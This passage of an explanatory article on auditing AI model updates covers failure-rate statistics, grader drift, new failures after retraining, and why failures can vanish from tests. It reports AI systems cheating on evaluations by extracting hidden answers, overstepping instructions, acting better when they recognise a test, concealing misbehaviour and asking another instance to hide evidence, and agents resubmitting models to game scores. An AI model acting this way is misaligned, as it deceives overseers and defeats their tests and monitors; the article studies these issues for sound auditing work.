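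The bound holds only if the runs are independent and the cases represent the use in question. A hundred runs of one prompt bound the failure rate for that prompt but provide very little evidence about the rate for others.

A low bound also doesn't show that anything improved, since the old rate may have been just as low. A convincing paired comparison needs at least six failures that vanish after the update, if no new ones appear. If the update had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Five coins all land the same way 6% of the time, and six do so 3% of the time. At a failure rate of 1%, finding six failures takes about 600 cases. At the 0.25% that thezvi gives for the more serious restriction-breaking by GPT-5.6 Sol, it takes about 2,400, and each is a long coding task. Auditors often choose requests likely to trigger the failure instead. This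 gives them more failures to compare, but the measured rate no longer describes ordinary use.

### Similar cases and many metrics

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent, but test cases rarely are. An auditor may well write 200 requests and phrase each in five ways to reach 1,000 cases. If a version treats all five phrasings alike, the 1,000 cases provide only as much evidence as 200, and the calculated standard error is too small. Miller's correction adds up the correlations within each group of related cases. For groups of equal size m, with an average correlation r between the scores within a group, it multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r. With five phrasings and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, and the paired interval for the fall from 6% to 4% widens to between −0.05 and 4.05 points, which includes zero.

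The correction can be large. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which has the same school math questions in many languages. Kaplan writes six phrasings of each question and treats the question as the unit, so 180 prompts count as 30 cases. Repeated runs of the same request also form a group, so a thousand requests run ten times each count as a thousand cases. According to a 2026 study by Messing that Kaplan cites, the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

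Auditors also tend to measure many things at once. Suppose the pharmacy's auditor tracks 20 independent kinds of failure and the update changes none of them. The probability that at least one will appear to have changed, at the usual 5% threshold, is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, McNemar's statistic has to exceed about 9.1 instead of 3.84, so the 8.0 from the worked example is too low. The same fall from 6% to 4% is therefore good evidence if the auditor chose that failure in advance, but rather weak evidence if it was the best result of 20. Checking a live system every week until the numbers look good also raises the chance of finding an improvement that isn't real.

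Comparing more than two versions also lowers the threshold. The four Claude versions in the research-agent scenario make six possible pairs, so the threshold falls to about 0.8%, and only the drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 passes it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models. Using six open models on 1,497 shared questions, Mandujano Reyes argues that claims that one model is better than another need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

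Combining everything into one score avoids multiple tests but can hide a real change. Kaplan trained two small models on harmful medical advice to make them worse. In a trial run covering seven kinds of misalignment, the overall score did not move, although the models had clearly shifted on two of them: whether they sought more resources for themselves and whether they accepted human oversight. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two and reported only those results. An auditor who notices something interesting among 20 metrics can likewise retest it on new cases before reporting it.

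### When the grader changes

A grader that is itself a language model may be updated between the two tests. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 answers from the pharmacy's assistant are bad in both tests. The old grader correctly flags 45 of them and wrongly flags 15 good answers, for a total of 60. The new grader correctly flags 36 and wrongly flags 4, for a total of 40. The recorded failure rate falls from 6% to 4%, although the true rate is still 5%.

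Kaplan argues that a grader doesn't have to be perfect to detect a change, because its errors cancel as long as they are the same before and after. This is true of false alarms, which add roughly the same amount to both rates. Missed failures make the change look smaller instead of cancelling. A grader that catches 60% of bad answers and raises no false alarms would record a true five-point fall as three points. Kaplan makes an exception for changes that fall entirely within the grader's blind spots. If the new version gives its dangerous advice in a form that the grader doesn't recognise, the recorded rate goes down.

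Using the same grader for both versions is necessary but may not be enough, because the new version may write differently and the grader may respond to the style. This is a particular risk if the grader belongs to the same model family as the new version, since model judges tend to prefer their own writing.

Auditors can guard against most of this by saving the old version's answers in full. They can then have one fixed snapshot of the grader mark both sets together, in mixed order and without version names. Having people check a sample from each version shows whether the grader makes similar errors on both. An auditor who kept only the old failure rate can't do any of this, and can't safely compare that rate with one from a different grader. Improving the grader is often not the best use of money, though. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the models' own variability, so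 more questions increased precision more than a better grader would have.

### New failures behind a better average

The 15 new failures in the worked example matter even if the update fixed more failures than it introduced. They are all on questions the old assistant handled well, and a pharmacist who has learned which questions those are will stop checking the answers.

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) made this problem measurable by defining how compatible an update is with what users have already learned. A shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes an experiment in which online workers judged whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could also pay to have the answer computed, which earned nothing.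 Marvin was right 80% of the time, so workers who accepted all its advice earned nothing on average. They could profit only by learning which boxes Marvin got wrong.

Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Teams earned more when the updated version made no new kinds of error, but when it did, they earned less than teams whose model was never updated, because people had to relearn when to trust it.

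The compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the worked example, it is 925 ÷ 940, or 98.4%. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to see what ordinary retraining would do. For predicting deaths in hospital, one update improved the overall performance measure from 0.68 to 0.77 but had a compatibility score of only 40%. This is an extreme case, because few real updates involve 25 times as much data. The researchers could raise compatibility by penalizing new errors during training, which reduced accuracy only slightly up to a point and more beyond it.

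Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied new failures after model updates in image recognition and called them negative flips. They trained one network design twice on the same images, changing only the random starting values. Both versions were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences are in each direction, replacing one version with the other creates new failures on about 5.2% of the images and removes old failures on about as many. An auditor who looked only at the removed failures would see many apparent repairs, but their only cause would be the change in random starting values.

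In one experiment, Yan and colleagues cut new failures from 6.4% of images to 2.4% by training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on cases the old one got right. Overall error stayed close to 30%. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut new failures to 1.7%, but that model was about 15 times as large.

Later researchers have varied these ideas. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists other methods, including setting a limit on new failures during training and choosing between the old and new answers case by case. It applies the idea to models that learn to decline questions they can't answer, which may also start declining questions they used to answer correctly. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies image classifiers that must learn new categories, and notes that protecting the old categories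 may make the model worse at the new ones. For language models, Cacioli reports that a 2024 method called MUSCLE reduced new failures by up to 40%. A provider that used none of these methods could expect some new failures after almost any retraining.

Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (*Model ChangeLists*, 2024) studied from the outside six updates to commercial services. When OpenAI updated a GPT-3 model in 2022, chiefly by adding reinforcement learning from human feedback, its average score on 4,470 questions rose by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score improved on 21.2% of the questions and got worse on 14%.

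The researchers wanted providers to publish a list of the kinds of input on which an update helped or hurt. To draft one, they used software to group similar inputs on which the two versions behaved differently, then checked and named the groups by hand. Google's image service improved on average between 2020 and 2022, but its accuracy at detecting stop signs fell by more than 60 points. Its accuracy at tagging people in black-and-white photographs fell by 17.7 points, which would matter to a newspaper with an old archive.

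After a Bonferroni correction, they counted 63 significant declines on such groups, all in image tagging. Not all 63 can fit their description of an update that helped overall but hurt a group, because one of the three image services got slightly worse overall. The declines they found in question answering were small, often on small groups, and none was statistically significant. The groups explained only 5% to 17% of the inconsistency between image-service versions, so a customer who read a list of them would still miss most of what changed.

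Most recently, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict new failures case by case in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They compared five pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On a set of 164 programming tasks, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and in each pair the new version failed 10 to 17 of the tasks the old one had solved. In another test, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, while Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. Each model answered only once, so some of these may be borderline cases in which a small change flipped the result.

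Sheng and Lu tested whether a model's confidence, or measures of how far its output had moved from the old version's, could predict the new failures. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, while measures of movement more often helped with harder mathematics and code. No signal worked best on every task, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. The signals require access to the model's internal values, so the pharmacy could not compute them for a model it can only call over the internet.

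These studies divide the number of new failures by different totals, so their rates are not directly comparable. Yan and colleagues divide by all cases, which gives 15 ÷ 1,000, or 1.5%, in the worked example. Sheng and Lu divide by the cases that the old version passed, which gives 15 ÷ 940, or 1.6%. The two rates are close when the old version rarely fails. But if it had passed only 43 of 164 tasks and the new version failed 10 of those 43, the rate would be 6% by Yan and colleagues' definition and 23% by Sheng and Lu's.

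### Gaps between groups of people

Sometimes the quantity of interest is a difference between groups, for example whether the assistant fails non-native speakers more often than native speakers. An update can change that gap as well, and measuring the change is harder than it looks. Ceross and Zhu simulate audits of this kind for simple yes-or-no classifiers. They compare a regularly updated model with a frozen copy of the original, and both judge the same fresh cases in each reporting period, so a change in the population can't pass for an effect of the updates. The target is

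D = average over periods of (size of the updated model's gap − size of the frozen model's gap),

where the size of a gap ignores which group does better. A negative D means that updating narrowed the gap.

Ignoring the direction creates a bias. Suppose the frozen model correctly identifies 50% of true cases in both groups, so that its real gap is zero. In a sample with 500 true cases from one group and 2,000 from the other, luck will favour one group or the other by a couple of points. Over many audits these errors would cancel if the auditor kept their signs. Without signs they all count as positive, and the average measured gap is 1.99 points. Now suppose the updated model identifies 55% in one group and 50% in the other. Its real gap is 5 points, large enough that luck rarely reverses it, and the average measured gap is 5.04. The true change is a rise of 5 points, but the audit on average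 reports

5.04 − 1.99 = 3.05 points.

Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate steadier but no closer to 5. Larger samples within each period do help, because they shrink the chance gaps. The bias can also work against the provider. If the update had closed a real gap of 5 points, the same calculation would have shown a reduction of only 3.05.

An audit can get the size of a change wrong and still get its direction right. In this example, a common type of 95% interval contained the true value in only 12% of 2,000 simulated audits. In 58% of the audits, it still led to the correct verdict that the gap had grown, and it led to a wrong verdict in none of the 2,000.

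In other settings the choice of interval changes the verdicts. Ceross and Zhu count an audit as conclusive if the whole interval lies on one side of a margin of half a point, or within it. They calculated the interval in three ways for 2,000 audits of 20 simulated update histories. The percentile method resamples the audit data many times and takes the middle 95% of the results. The basic method flips that interval around the estimate and keeps its width. The reduced-size method is like the basic one but uses smaller resamples.

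| Interval | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Inconclusive | Wrong among conclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 1,919 | 3.7% |
| Basic | 376 | 43 | 1,581 | 10.3% |
| Reduced-size basic | 508 | 64 | 1,428 | 11.2% |

On the same data, the basic interval gives almost five times as many correct verdicts as the percentile interval, and fourteen times as many wrong ones. Thirteen of the 43 wrong verdicts were that updating had reduced the gap when it had not. A client who is paying for an answer may well prefer the basic interval, so the auditor should choose the method and the margin before seeing the results. These numbers come from simulations of one family of simple models, and the ranking of the methods changed in other settings, so they don't show which interval is best for a language model.

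An update can narrow the gap between two groups and still harm one of them. Ceross and Zhu also applied the comparison to employment predictions from United States census records. When each record counted equally, regular updating narrowed the gap in false positives between Black and white people by 0.69 points on average. When they weighted the records by the number of people each represents, updating widened it by 0.53 points. Updating raised the false-positive rate for Black people in both calculations.

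## Why a failure can disappear from tests when nobody knows the cause

Suppose the pharmacy assistant's failure rate on the test fell from 6% to 4%, and the auditor has ruled out chance. At least six explanations fit. The supplier may have fixed the fault in general, so that the model asks about other medicines whenever it should. The model may have become more capable overall, so that it identifies more of the risks. The supplier may have trained it on the conversations that customers reported, without changing how it handles similar ones. A filter may catch more of the bad answers. The model may recognise the auditor's requests as a test and answer them more carefully. Or the second test may have used different settings, prompts or grading from the first.

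All six look the same on the original test. They differ in where the old failure rate should come back.

| Explanation | Where the old rate should return | Test that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| General repair | Nowhere | The lower rate survives all the tests below |
| Greater ability | The hardest cases | Cases of increasing difficulty |
| Narrow patch | Similar requests outside the training data | Paraphrases, new languages, longer conversations |
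| Outer filter | Wherever the filter is absent or weak | Runs with the filter off |
| Evaluation awareness | Real use | Realistic settings |
| Changed test conditions | The old conditions | Both versions under the same conditions |

Several of these explanations can be true of one update, and a single test rarely shows which ones are. For instance, auditors can't distinguish a general repair from a filter by testing paraphrases alone, because a good filter catches paraphrases too.

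### Repairs, ability and narrow patches

If a repair is general, the failure will stay rare in every kind of case, including those nobody has thought of. No auditor can test all of them, so the evidence for a general repair always consists of unsuccessful attempts to bring the failure back.

Greater ability can have much the same effect without anyone aiming for it. A model with more knowledge of drug interactions will less often fail to ask about them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that its larger models tended to do better than its smaller ones when the company reran conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. If greater ability explains the pharmacy's drop in failures, the new version should do better on moderately difficult cases and still fail the hardest. Repairing a habit, such as answering before asking questions, should help at every level of difficulty.

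Greater ability does less to reduce failures that come from a model's preferences, and it can make some of them worse. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol to be more persistent, and suspects this is partly why the model oversteps its instructions more often than GPT-5.5.

A narrow patch trains the model on reported prompts paired with better answers. How far the improvement spreads depends on what the model learns from these examples. If every reported conversation mentions the blood thinner warfarin, the model can learn to ask what other medicines the user takes when it sees "warfarin", but still fail to ask when the user mentions a different drug. OpenAI says it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them. Such a retest can reveal a narrow patch only if it includes prompts worded differently from those in the report.

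The card's figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, show that a familiar test can mislead. OpenAI tested its models on a set of known attacks and on a set of stronger attacks in largely the same format. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate fell from 35% to 0.2% on the known attacks, but only from 58% to 30% on the stronger ones. Someone who saw only the first result would have thought the problem was solved. This pattern could come from a narrow patch or from a general improvement not yet large enough to stop the stronger attacks as reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 9% of the stronger attacks, so by then much of the progress extended beyond the known set.

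GPT-5.6 Sol repeats far fewer of the flagged errors, but it made only slightly fewer factual errors overall in the same conversations. The selection effect that thezvi pointed out could explain this difference, and so could training on users' reports. OpenAI could check for the effect of training by collecting errors that GPT-5.5 makes in conversations nobody has reported. If GPT-5.6 Sol repeats those as rarely as the flagged ones, there is no sign that training specifically fixed the reported errors.

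Paraphrases are the easiest way to test for a narrow patch, but the test is weak because a supplier can include paraphrases in the training data. New languages and longer conversations differ more from the reported cases. The auditor also needs to run the old version on these new cases, since they may be harder. Suppose the old version fails 6% of the English requests and 9% of their Polish translations. If the new version fails 4% in English and 9% in Polish, the update did not lower the failure rate in Polish. If it fails 4% in English and 6% in Polish, the rate has fallen by a third in both languages, but an auditor who looked only at the new version's results might suspect a narrow patch.

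### Filters that catch more

Suppose a model gives a bad answer to 4% of requests, and a filter catches 75% of the bad answers. Users then see a failure on 1% of requests. If the provider installs a filter that catches 95%, they see

4% × (1 − 0.95) = 0.2%.

The visible rate has fallen by four fifths, and the model is exactly as it was.

For users who always go through the filter, this is a real improvement as long as the filter works as well on their requests as it does on the test requests. If the provider built it mainly from English examples and it catches only half of the bad answers in Polish, Polish speakers still get bad answers 2% of the time. An attacker who finds wording that the filter misses gets them at the model's full 4% rate, and so does a customer who buys the same model through a service without the filter.

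OpenAI's card describes a new two-step filter for GPT-5.6 Sol. A classifier monitors the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and pauses the answer if they suggest that something harmful is coming. A separate check then decides whether to block it. Both steps must work for a harmful answer to be blocked, so their success rates multiply. If the classifier flags 97% of the harmful answers and the check blocks 98% of those, the filter stops about 95%.

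The card also shows why the model and its filters need separate measurements. On OpenAI's test of severe biological misuse, GPT-5.6 Sol without filters gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of requests, compared with 4.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls this a slight regression in safety. The newer model also refused fewer harmless requests. With the new filter, fewer dangerous answers may nevertheless reach users than before, and an auditor who tested only the finished product might report that the model had become safer.

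Running the tests with the filters off shows whether the filters are hiding the failure, and OpenAI runs many of its own safety tests that way. An outside auditor usually can't turn the filters off, but can look for indirect signs of them, such as answers that break off midway or a rise in refusals of harmless requests. An auditor looking for these signs in ChatGPT could end up measuring a different model, because when a harmless prompt triggers the safeguards, OpenAI offers the user an easy way to retry it on a less capable model.

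### A different test

Some drops in failure rates come from changes in the test rather than the system. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found an extreme example of how much scoring rules can matter when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It was estimating the length of software task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these numbers robust. An auditor who changed the counting rule between two versions of a model could find a very large difference even if both versions behaved the same way.

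The choice of tasks can even change which model appears to cheat more. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On cybersecurity tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded attempted cheating in 12% of samples for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15% for GPT-5.5. METR adds that the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

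Sometimes the provider replaces a safeguard in the prompt with training. OpenAI tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompts that told them not to overwrite users' data. It trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without those prompts, and Sol's score for avoiding overwrites was slightly lower than GPT-5.5's. This comparison is fair for the two products, but to compare the models themselves, OpenAI would have to run both with the extra prompts or both without.

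The remedy is to run the old version under the new conditions. If the pharmacy's old assistant now also fails 4% of the time, the update did not cause the drop.

### Models that recognise a test

Suppose a model fails 10% of the time, except when it recognises a test, and then it never fails. If it recognises 20% of the auditor's requests, it can fail only on the other 80%:

measured rate = 10% × (1 − 0.20) = 8%.

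If the next version recognises 90% of the tests, the measured failure rate is 1%. Customers still see a 10% failure rate, because their requests are real. The pharmacy's drop from 6% to 4% would take a much smaller rise in recognition, from 40% to 60%, with the same 10% failure rate in real use.

When a model behaves well on anything that looks like a test, paraphrasing the test, translating it or switching off the filters can't expose the failure. Kaplan calls evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognise a test, the blind spot of any instrument that works by observing behaviour.

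The example makes two strong assumptions: that the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, and that the change is always for the better. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. Evidence that a model does one of these does not show that it does the others.

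Some models clearly do act on their awareness of being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend), published a study of training against such behaviour. They trained OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and covert actions became rarer in their tests. They also changed the models' reasoning about being evaluated to see how this affected their behaviour. According to Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, such reasoning caused fewer covert actions, so part of the measured gain may reflect awareness of the test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises the same result by saying that removing the awareness reliably increased misbehaviour.

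This shows that awareness contributed to the low rates, but not that the training failed. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test. Training lowers its failure rate in unrecognised cases from 10% to 6%, while recognition rises from 20% to 50%. The measured rate then falls from 8% to 3%, a drop of more than 60%, while the rate in real use falls by only 40%. The training worked, but the test overstated its effect. To separate the two effects, researchers need the failure rates before and after training in runs where the model did not suspect a test. A provider can also raise awareness unintentionally. Heidari and colleagues report that in the OpenAI and Apollo study, spoken awareness rose sharply after reinforcement learning aimed only at capability.

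The size of the effect differs in other studies. Heidari and colleagues cite work by Knecht and others in which adding or removing such statements barely changed the answers of open reasoning models. They also cite a study in which awareness made the open model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a security test. In a third study, models trained on documents about how evaluations are designed scored as safer without mentioning a test. The models and tasks differ, so no single correction factor could apply to all audits.

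Awareness of being tested can also raise the failure rate. OpenAI points out that a model that thinks it is in a toy environment may be careless because nothing seems to be at stake. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that the effect depends on the kind of test a model thinks it is taking, and links a model's belief that its capabilities are being tested to greater compliance. A model that stops suspecting it is being tested could therefore fail less often in tests, for reasons unrelated to any repair.

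### What models say and what they recognise

Evaluators usually measure awareness by having another model search the tested model's written reasoning for statements such as "this looks like a test". The UK's AI Security Institute found that this method can be badly misleading when it compared two versions of Claude. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% in Opus 4.5 to 2.3% in Opus 4.6. But when the institute asked the models after each interaction whether they had been in an evaluation, correct detection rose from 12.5% to 45.5%.

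The two measures imply opposite corrections. Suppose, as in the worked example, that the model never fails when it recognises a test. If its answers afterwards accurately show how often it recognised one, the measured failure rate would fall by 38% with no change in real use. If its spontaneous mentions are the accurate measure, the measured rate would rise by 10%. Neither measure is reliable, because mentions miss whatever the model leaves unsaid, and asking afterwards may prompt a suspicion that the model did not have while it was working.

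Researchers have therefore tried to detect awareness of being tested from a model's activations. Heidari and colleagues found that a simple detector could distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations to some extent in all six open models they studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness in their text, and the detector's score hardly predicted which answers would show it. The internal difference between tests and conversations may also reflect only their format.

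Donnelly and colleagues wanted a case in which they knew the right answer. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep adding the sign but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the activations that came before it, using three families of interpretability methods, but none did so reliably.

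The experiment was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the model relied on conspicuous cues. But the sign may not represent exactly what an auditor cares about. When a prompt identified Qwen as one of the invented models, it added the sign for nearly all questions from a multiple-choice knowledge test, 15% of real conversations, and only 5% of requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. It seems to have learned to flag exam questions more than safety tests. The detectors' failure is still a reason not to accept a clean internal reading as proof that a model didn't know it was being tested.

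A more practical response is to make the test resemble real use. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, deletes the last answer and has the new model write another. A grader then counts the failures. OpenAI found that models hardly ever reasoned about grading or monitoring in these simulations, but did so considerably more in some of its artificial tests. For coding agents, which also need files and tools, another model imitates the tools' responses. When OpenAI gave a model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

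Simulated rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT typically differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.5, which is as large as the pharmacy's drop from 6% to 4%. OpenAI therefore compares a simulation of the new model with one of the old model, so that errors common to both can cancel.

### When fewer visible failures are bad news

Apollo Research also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to OpenAI's card, the model said it was in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The card notes that this could mean GPT-5.6 Sol notices tests less often, or that it notices them without saying so.

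The rest of the card doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and found slightly more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. This makes it less likely that the model stopped thinking about evaluation. OpenAI also tested whether the model could shape its written reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 1.3% of cases where the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Success is still rare, which weighs against large-scale deliberate concealment. A model can also leave a suspicion unsaid without trying to hide it.

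Even when GPT-5.6 Sol recognised a test, it often misunderstood what the test was for. In one of Apollo's assessments of whether models deliberately underperform, it was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. Knowing that the model suspected a test is therefore not enough to predict how the suspicion changed its behaviour.

METR had seen GPT-5.6 Sol cheat, and OpenAI had told it of incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour. METR took some reassurance from this, arguing that because OpenAI had detected and reported these fairly obvious faults, it would probably also detect more dangerous ones, such as systematic power-seeking. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. This is plausible because, in one reported incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another instance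 of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* sets this reassurance beside Apollo's finding and calls the combination unnerving. Catching clumsy misbehaviour is also weak evidence about skilful misbehaviour, because any faults a monitor can't detect are missing from its results. METR's inference works best for failures only slightly harder to spot than those already found.

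A low failure rate can make both a repair and successful concealment more likely, because it rules out open misbehaviour. It can therefore be reassuring even though, as METR worries, it can also be a bad sign. Suppose that before a test an auditor thinks there is a 70% chance that a model misbehaves openly, a 25% chance that it is safe and a 5% chance that it misbehaves only where nobody can see. The test finds nothing, which rules out the first possibility. The chance that the model is safe rises to 25 ÷ 30, or 83%, and the chance of hidden misbehaviour rises to 5 ÷ 30, or 17%.

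With these invented numbers, the expected harm is higher after the clean test only if hidden misbehaviour does more than six times as much harm as open misbehaviour. There is no reason for the pharmacy's forgotten questions to be hidden, so a lower rate there is almost certainly an improvement. But if an agent can disable its own monitoring, its hidden misbehaviour could plausibly do more than six times as much harm.

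The starting estimate of 5% matters just as much, and it depends on the training. If a developer penalises every bad intention that a monitor finds in the model's reasoning, the model can learn to have fewer bad intentions or to stop writing them down. Either would lower the monitor's count. This is why METR counted OpenAI's avoidance of training against the reasoning in its favour. A developer could address much of the worry by showing that it did not train on the signal that later fell, and by keeping some monitors out of training. It could also plant hidden faults in copies of the model and see whether its auditors find them. Low failure rates in real traffic would help if the monitor can detect failures that the model tries to conceal.

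METR says ruling out learned evasion requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, so an ordinary test before release can't do it. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

### Ten failures reduced by automated researchers

A developer with full access can design an experiment that rules out several of the rival explanations. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did this for ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. They used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to invent training methods for small open models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, shared their results and tried about 150 methods. Each method was trained for about 30 minutes on one processor.

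Every failure had three to five public tests that the agents knew by name, though they never saw the scored questions. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

The researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on each test by geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 0% of the gap on three tests would have an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero. This penalises narrow patches, because a very low result on one test greatly reduces the combined score. The researchers needed this precaution because improvements did not generalise when the agents optimised for a single test.

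The researchers also kept one test per failure secret from the agents. For prompt injection, the agents worked on tests that hide the instruction in a text, while the secret test used a tool-using agent. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret test for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then used the secret tests to choose among the leading methods, so these tests were no longer an independent check on that choice. The chosen methods also had to pass a check with Petri, a program that uses one model to generate scenarios and exchange up to five turns with the tested model. Failures fell in almost every Petri comparison too, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

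This is good evidence against a narrow patch. It also rules out an outer filter, since each method had to change the model itself. But the secret tests were chosen to involve the same mechanism as the known ones. A method that stops a model lying under pressure may not stop it lying when instructed to, which Chen and colleagues treat as a different mechanism. They also didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further reinforcement learning, which a real model may go through before its next release.

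All ten methods reduced the ability to follow precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check for lost ability missed these drops because, with 200 prompts, it could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these they resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, and in ten they imitated a test's format in the training data. None of the methods the researchers finally reported came from cheating.

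In a trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was the target of the optimisation, so it was no longer an independent check. The researchers rejected methods that increased evaluation awareness, which was sensible but depends on being able to measure that awareness.

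None of this required anyone to know why the failures occurred. Before each run, the agent had to write a short paper explaining why the failure arises and how its method should help. One paper argued that models give in to users because earlier training rewards agreement, not holding a position. The explanation is plausible, and freezing the text before the results came in kept the agent from inventing an explanation to fit them. But the researchers selected methods by their scores, and a method can score well even if the explanation behind it is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research of this kind can look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Public tests limit that danger for failures people already know how to measure, but they can't show whether the agent was right about the cause.

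## Finding out what caused a change

To learn why a failure became rarer, a supplier has to change one thing at a time and watch the rate. Suppose the pharmacy's supplier suspects that the failures came from a line in the old system prompt telling the assistant to keep its answers short. The update deleted that line, along with much else. Three results would make the suspicion credible. Putting the line back into the new version would return the failure rate to 6%. Deleting only that line from the old version would lower the rate to 4%. The supplier would also use the explanation to correctly predict something nobody has tested yet, for instance that the old assistant tended to skip questions about allergies, since those make an answer longer too.

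The first two results would show that the line matters. The third would support the supplier's idea of how it matters, which the supplier needs to guess where else the failure might occur.

### Reverting one change at a time

If the provider can run the system with and without each change, the simplest method is to give both versions the same test cases and compare their failure rates. Removing one part to see what it did is called an ablation, and returning the whole system to its earlier state is called a rollback. A rollback is a quick repair, but it shows only that the cause is somewhere in the update.

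OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 because of its flattery. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said it suspected a combination of changes, including how the model used feedback, recent data and stored memories. The account reports no experiment in which OpenAI removed one change and kept the rest.

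OpenAI normally tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, which can't reveal a fault that appears only in the combination. It also tested the combined model, but no test before launch specifically tracked sycophancy. The standard test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that the update had started to reward, so the trial was likely to favour the answers that caused the trouble. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

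According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's system prompts from before and after the rollback, and looked for differences that could explain the flattery. But the weights had also changed, so the comparison couldn't show whether the prompt or the weights were responsible.

Testing changes one at a time can also be misleading when their effects depend on each other. Suppose the pharmacy's update deleted the line about short answers and also retrained the model on reported conversations. If the improvement needs both changes, making only one leaves the failure rate at 6%, and undoing either one in the new version returns it to 6%. If either change is enough, making only one lowers the rate to 4%, and undoing only one in the new version has no effect. The supplier can distinguish these cases only by testing all four combinations. With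 ten changes there are 1,024 combinations, so testing each with a thousand requests would take about a million requests.

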